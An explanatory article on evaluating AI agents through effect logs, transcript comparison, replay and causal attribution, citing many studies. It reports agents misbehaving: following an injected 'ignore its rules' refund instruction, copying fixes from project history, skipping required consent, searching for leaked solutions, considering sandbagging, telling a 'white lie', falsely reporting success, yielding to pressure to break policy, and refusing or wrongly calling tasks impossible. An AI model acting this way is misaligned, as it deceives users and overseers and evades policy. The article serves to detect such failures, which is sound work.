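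Copied requests can contain details of the system they came from. When The Conversation, a news publisher, copied live traffic to a new server, requests appeared to wait there for nearly a second, although another measurement showed delays of less than 10 milliseconds. The monitoring software was counting from each request's arrival at the old server because the copy still carried that timestamp. Removing the timestamp fixed the problem. Login tokens and order numbers in copied requests can mislead an agent in the same way.

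### Tasks that no agent could complete

Even in a constant environment, a team may not know whether a failure is the agent's fault. If a warehouse robot keeps failing to deliver packages, it may be planning badly, or a pallet may be blocking every route. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe to distinguish the two cases:

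1. AIProbe generates thousands of tasks by varying settings such as the position of obstacles, the start and the goal. It divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so the tasks cover the whole range.
2. A planner searches for a safe sequence of actions that completes each task. It can take the same actions as the agent but uses none of the agent's training or assumptions. It tries actions in a simulator and goes back a step when it reaches an unsafe state.
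3. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe blames the environment.

In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. It failed 6,815 of 10,000 tasks on average, but the planner couldn't solve any of those either, so the agent had completed every task that seemed possible. When the researchers deliberately gave the agent a faulty model of the grid, it also failed about 2,140 of the 3,185 solvable tasks.

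The planner can be wrong about what is possible, because its search was limited to an hour and a half per task and could have missed a solution. It also needs a simulator and a manageable number of possible actions. The agents in these tests steered aircraft or played simple games, but an office agent can write any email or database query, which is too many possibilities for a planner to search.

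A known solution can replace the planner. *ProbeAgent* (2026) includes a reference solution with each of its tests. A team comparing two versions could replay that solution before and after each pair of runs, if the team can undo the changes. If the solution no longer works, something in the environment has probably broken, whichever agent was running. Arize recommends recording the cause of each failure so that a timeout or an expired login doesn't count as a bad decision by the agent.

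*ProbeAgent* also checks whether an agent repeats an error in a related environment. For example, an agent might calculate a total from a spreadsheet but never save the report. If it also fails to save its report in a similar database task, a quirk of the first environment is less likely to be the cause.

### A harness defect that looked like a better model

A fault that stays the same across runs can still affect only one of the versions being compared. Besides the agent's own harness, a test has what Anthropic calls an evaluation harness, the software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. In the talk that Arize recounts, Buleandra described testing how well a newer model worked as a data analyst. It scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and he was about to report the improvement to Anthropic's researchers.

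He read the transcripts first. The newer model often added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This is reasonable, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize doesn't explain what the defect was or how many of the nine points remained.

Resetting the environment or alternating the runs would not have helped, because both models had used the same faulty harness. More runs would only have made the nine points look more convincing, since the difference in behaviour was real. A reference solution could have exposed the defect, but only if its queries also had no LIMIT clause. After repairing a fault like this, a team has to rerun the baseline as well as the candidate, because the baseline's old score includes failures that the harness caused.

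## What transcripts add to a comparison of effects

A comparison of effects can show that one agent version issues store credit more often than another, but not why. In the refund example, run B may have issued store credit because the card refund failed, because the agent read an outdated policy, or because the customer asked for credit halfway through the conversation. All three would leave the same records. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language-model judges of agents that handle transactions, makes a similar point about database checks. They don't depend on a judge noticing a problem, but a team still has to read the transcript to find where the agent's behaviour went wrong.

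### Finding where two runs diverged

The simplest method is to line up two transcripts and look for the first difference. Docker's replay package does this for recorded agent sessions. It compares the names and arguments of the tool calls turn by turn, including those by sub-agents. It ignores the agent's messages, because two runs "almost always word things differently while doing exactly the same work". It stops at the first difference, on the grounds that everything afterwards follows from it, and reports how many turns matched and whether the runs made different calls or one run ended before the other. The latest version of Docker's software no longer includes the package.

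Suppose the two refund runs made these calls:

| Turn | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer | Look up order 17 |
| 2 | Look up order 17 | Look up the customer |
| 3 | Read the refund policy | Read the refund policy |
| 4 | Refund $49.99 to the card | Refund $49.99 as store credit |

The package would report that the runs differed in the first turn and that no turns matched. But the order of the two lookups is harmless. The difference that explains the store credit is in turn 4, which the package never reaches.

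Ignoring messages doesn't remove every difference in wording. The text of an email is an argument of the tool that sends it, so two runs that send equivalent emails with different wording will count as different. The package can also miss a real difference, because it doesn't compare what the tools return. If both runs request the same payment and only one payment goes through, the package will report identical behaviour unless the agents then act differently.

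Tools for ordinary programs can keep comparing two runs after they differ. *Dual Execution for On the Fly Fine Grained Execution Comparison* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that compared two simultaneous runs of an email program, one of which saved a copy of a sent email while the other did not. When the runs took different branches in the code, the tool recorded the differing steps until both runs reached the point where the branches rejoined, then resumed the comparison. It also gave both runs the same inputs at the same time, because random timing could otherwise cause up to half of the differences.

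An agent has no source code that determines where two runs must meet again, so a team has to align them another way. The tianpan.co blog post *Agent State Diff* recommends matching turns by purpose, so that an extra lookup appears as one insertion and doesn't shift every later turn. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed runs of web agents wherever they visit the same state, and calls the last state they share before diverging the "bifurcation point". For most of the agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page.

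After comparing effects, a team can also work backwards from an effect, such as the store credit, by finding the call that issued it and reading the turns leading up to that call. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reading about five turns on either side of an event can be more helpful than reading whole transcripts.

### Why the first difference need not be the cause

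Even a correctly identified first difference may have nothing to do with the result. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. In 515 cases, the same model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Among these runs, those that began with the less common choice of tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with about 49% for the whole group, so the first tool did not predict how a run would end. Successful and failed runs did not differ measurably in which tools they had used until about three-quarters of the way through.

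Lee concludes that agents drift gradually away from the usual solution and that this drift causes failures. The data support the first claim better than the second, since an agent that has already made a mistake may turn to unusual tools to recover from it. Lee's measure also uses only the names of the tools, so it would miss an early mistake in an argument, such as a wrong customer number.

The call that does the harm can be as misleading as the first difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to make the refund, makes it and writes a confirmation. The refund call did the damage, but it only carried out a decision from the previous step.

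*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, adds that knowing when an error began doesn't explain why it began, because the same visible error can have different causes. Reading more transcripts may not reveal the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite a study of multi-agent systems in which failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs.

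### Changing one factor at a time

To test an explanation, a team has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. In an example from tianpan.co, an agent that worked last week fails today, after changes to the model version, the set of tools and one of the documents. The team first restores the old tools and documents, but the agent still fails. The team then restores the old model, and the agent succeeds. This points to the new model, although the team would need several runs at each stage to rule out chance.

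If the suspected cause arose during a run, the team can start from a state saved partway through. AG2's documentation describes a command that replays a recorded session up to a chosen turn, changes one message and lets the agent continue. The command reuses the model's stored responses for the earlier turns. The team also has to restore the databases and files to their state at that turn, or the agent's conversation won't match the environment.

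A saved state can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always behaved the same as each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades were the same throughout, so a pass-or-fail check would have missed the problem, as would comparing the copies with each other. A team can detect it by comparing a restored run with one that continued without interruption.

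Shah's method goes back to one step of a failed run, keeps everything before it and has the agent choose again. It repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's output, edit the conversation or switch to another model.

When an agent chooses again at an early step, it also chooses again at every later one, which makes it harder to identify the step that mattered. Suppose an agent's only important decision comes at step 3, where it chooses a wrongful refund 30% of the time, and a team starts with a run that ended in such a refund. If the agent chooses again from step 1 or step 3, 30% of the new runs will end in a wrongful refund, because both include a new choice at step 3. If it chooses again from step 4, all of them will. Steps 1 and 3 look equally important, so Shah picks the latest step at which choosing again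 still changes the outcome, which is step 3.

Two mistakes can also cause a failure together. Suppose a wrongful refund goes out only if the agent misreads the policy and skips a check that would have caught the error. Correcting either mistake prevents the refund, so each one seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an example with two equally necessary mistakes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples like this one, where the answer was known in advance.

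A rerun can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for that step leads to success. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time from that point anyway, three useless replacements would produce at least one success 49% of the time.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to correct for this. They simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 failed runs by small models that kept failing the same tasks. Thirteen models then read each transcript and proposed one replacement action at one step. For each proposal, the researchers restored the state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They did the same with the agent's original action and calculated

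causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved 51.3 percentage points, although none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. The placebo, which repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, made a large difference, with the agent succeeding 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five after its original action. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which worked in three of five attempts, compared with none for the original action. Changing the action at either step could apparently rescue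 the run.

Canale and Soulis warn that an effective repair doesn't identify the root cause. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and makes the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can fix the refund. For a team comparing an old prompt with a new one, step 5 is usually the more useful step to find, because it suggests that the new prompt has made the agent less likely to read the policy.

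### What equal effects can hide

So far, the transcript has helped to explain a difference that the effects had already revealed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that transcripts also reveal problems that outcomes hide. Their target is the practice of judging an agent only by whether it passes, but several of their examples would escape a full comparison of effects too:

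- Some coding agents found the fix for a bug in the project's later history and copied it. The edited file could be identical to one from an agent that had worked out the fix itself.
- Web agents went ahead without the user input that a policy required. An order looks the same in the database whether or not the customer agreed to it.
- OpenAI's model o3 looked for a leaked solution in a task's metadata and didn't find it. An unsuccessful search changes nothing.
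- In another test, o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly.

*Trilemma* (2026) has a more recent example of troubling reasoning. A colleague had privately told the model Kimi K3 that she would fail at a task. Kimi K3 took the task itself and told the team that it wanted more experience in that area. In its reasoning, it had called this explanation "a white lie". The message is an effect, but it doesn't show that the model considered the explanation untrue.

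An agent can also mislead a user and still complete the task. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool blocked the delivery. The agent acknowledged the failure in one run but claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both runs, the agent later got permission and delivered the clips, so the final states matched and both runs received full marks.

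Such problems may be common. Advani cites a study of τ-Bench in which 27% to 78% of runs marked as successful had violated the required procedure. That study relied partly on language-model judges, so the figures depend on the judges' accuracy.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent gets its results matters, because an evaluation is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied a fix from a project's history will fail when the history doesn't contain one. The opposing view, that only results matter and nobody should dictate how an agent gets them, is stronger for a team that tests its agent in the same environment its customers use, because those results don't have to predict behavior anywhere else. Even that team would want to know about a skipped confirmation before a customer complains.

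### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on τ-Bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, or on which better agents did relatively worse, and used these tasks to write a rubric for recognizing faulty ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to transcripts of failed runs, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

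Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key required something that the airline's policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a flight with different dates in the reservation and the database. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The percentage doubled because the researchers halved the number of tasks. An average of 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of 25 tasks is 10, so nearly all the successes had come from the sound tasks. The increase is therefore less dramatic than Kirgis and colleagues suggest when they describe it as capability that the benchmark had hidden. The corrected score is a fairer measure of the agents, but it doesn't show how many of the faulty tasks they would pass if somebody repaired them.

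For people who compare runs, the study's more useful finding is that pass rates alone could not have shown which tasks were faulty. Comparing two runs directly avoids the nine conflicts with policy but not the ambiguous instructions.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and identify runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

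A comparison of effects would also reveal this difference, since an improper refund appears in the database. The transcript adds the reason, that the agent gave way after the customer insisted. That helps the team decide what to fix, because an agent that gives in to pressure needs a different remedy from one that misread the policy.

### Runs that changed nothing

Effects contain the least information when an agent changes nothing, as in the ThinkingBox runs where the agent gave up after an error or never tried.

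The AI Security Institute searched 6,390 transcripts for the reasons behind such failures. The transcripts recorded agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. One agent refused to take part in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that nobody could solve the task with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

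A state diff may be empty because the agent refused, a filter blocked it, or it gave up. If a new model version stops making refunds, the team needs to know which happened, because it may need to change the prompt after a refusal or contact the provider about a blocked request.

Such cases are hard to find automatically. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed some because models refuse in many ways. They recommend reading a sample of transcripts by hand before relying on any automatic search.

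### What the agent consulted

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) argues that an answer is correct only if the agent reached it from the right evidence. Suppose a manager asks whether an employee named Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer was about to leave. An agent finds a report from 12 March and answers yes. The answer may be true, but the report doesn't support it, because Morgan could not have read it on 5 March.

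GroundEval, Flynt's software, works from a record of what the agent searched for and opened. A person approves a list of rules, such as which documents an employee may see and where the agent must look before it claims that something doesn't exist. A program checks the record against these rules. In one test, the agent had to determine whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion. It opened meeting transcripts that the employee's role did not allow, and GroundEval counted seven violations. Reading them changed nothing, so a comparison of state diffs would not have shown the violations.

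Flynt's best-known example is less convincing. An agent claimed that nobody had created a certain page, but the page existed and the agent had not opened it. Two language models rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval gave it 0.000. That zero is only for the answer, which was wrong, and the agent's use of evidence scored 0.273. The two judges had seen only the question and the answer, not the record of searches. The example shows that a judge can rate a plausible answer highly when it has nothing to check it against, but checking against an ordinary answer key would have revealed the mistake. All three of Flynt's worked examples have wrong answers, so none of them shows a right answer based on the wrong evidence.

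*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that an agent can skip a step and still produce the correct result. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of those runs. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. For a full-price refund, the amount and the reply to the customer match those in the correct run.

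Mohammadi used a small language model, Qwen2.5 14B, to look for faults. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged runs whose fault had left the reply unchanged at the same rate as correct runs. Given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. The test was easy because correct runs always followed the same six-step procedure. Real agents vary their steps, so a missing one is harder to recognize.

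### How much of this needs a full transcript

Several of these problems are visible without the agent's messages or reasoning. An effect log shows a refund that the agent later reversed. It may also show a forbidden request that the system rejected, if the request reached the recorder first. In Mohammadi's study, a simple program caught all 50 cases of the missing eligibility check from the list of tool calls alone, by applying the rule that the check must come before the refund. GroundEval needs only the agent's searches, the documents it opened and its answer.

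The transcript may be the only evidence of whether the customer consented, what the agent told people, and how it reasoned, but this evidence is not always reliable.

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Advani found this in AppWorld as well as in customer service. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, 75.8% were recorded as successes. The models in that test are old, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents. Of the unfaithful claims it collected, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done," but it had uploaded them to the main repository, while the request for review was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy. A comparison with a successful run would have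 shown that the branch was in the wrong place.

An agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what drove its action. Both Flynt and Mohammadi warn about this, but the studies Flynt cites date from 2023, so they don't show how often it happens with current models. Advani reports a related problem with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before acting. False successes made up 79% of its failures, the highest share among eight model families, and its reasoning tended to justify the conclusion that the task was complete rather than check it.

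A team can test an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstance it cites. If the agent in run B wrote that it issued store credit because the customer's card had expired, the team can restore the state before the refund, supply a valid card and rerun the agent from there several times. If the agent still issues store credit just as often, the expired card was probably not the reason. Such tests can also reveal influences a reader would be unlikely to guess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The models then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

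### Errors by transcript judges

Most teams have too many transcripts to read, so they ask a language model to read them, and its mistakes become part of the comparison. In the τ-Bench Airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, but the researchers agreed with only 23 of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were faulty. The models missed very few faulty tasks, so they were useful for deciding what to check by hand, but their counts alone would have been far too high.

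A judge that reliably finds one kind of fault can still miss another. Qwen2.5 14B, which had found every missing step in Mohammadi's test, flagged only 9 of 50 runs in which the agent made up a promise in its reply. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty.

When faults are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can make many warnings wrong. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, nearly half of the judge's warnings could be wrong if 5% of real runs were faulty.

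People don't agree perfectly either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared error labels from GPT-5.6-sol with those from two people. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other (86.8%). That is encouraging, although two readers can agree on many of the 17 possible labels just by finding that they don't apply.

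Agreement is lower when the task is to locate a mistake. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, two models reading the same failed run chose the same step 62% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna the same questions twice, it chose the same step on 74% of the runs.

A judge can also skew a comparison by making more mistakes with one version than with the other. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a team can't generally measure them on one agent and assume they hold for another. Suppose the baseline and the candidate both break a policy in 10% of runs, but the candidate writes more confidently, so the judge notices 80% of the baseline's violations and only 50% of the candidate's. The judge will report violations in 8% of the baseline's runs and 5% of the candidate's, making the candidate seem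 safer. A team can avoid this by checking a random sample of transcripts from each version, including runs the judge did not flag.

### Which record answers which question

The table below is for a team that has both an effect log and snapshots. The tool-call column includes the results the tools returned.

| Question | Effects | Tool calls | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records did the run change? | Yes | Only what the tools report | Only what the tools report |
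| Did the customer pay twice? | Yes | Not if a reply got lost | Not if a reply got lost |
| Did the agent try something that the system blocked? | Only if the recorder logs rejected requests | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent check eligibility before the refund? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which documents did the agent open? | Only if the recorder logs reads | Yes, except those opened by scripts | Yes, except those opened by scripts |
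| Did the customer agree to the change? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Did the agent refuse, or try and give up? | No | Partly | Usually |
| Did the agent tell the customer the truth? | Not without its messages | Not without its messages | Often, but some claims need checking against the effects |
| What reason did the agent give? | No | No | Yes, if it gave one |
| What caused the difference between two runs? | No | Suggests causes to test | Suggests causes to test |
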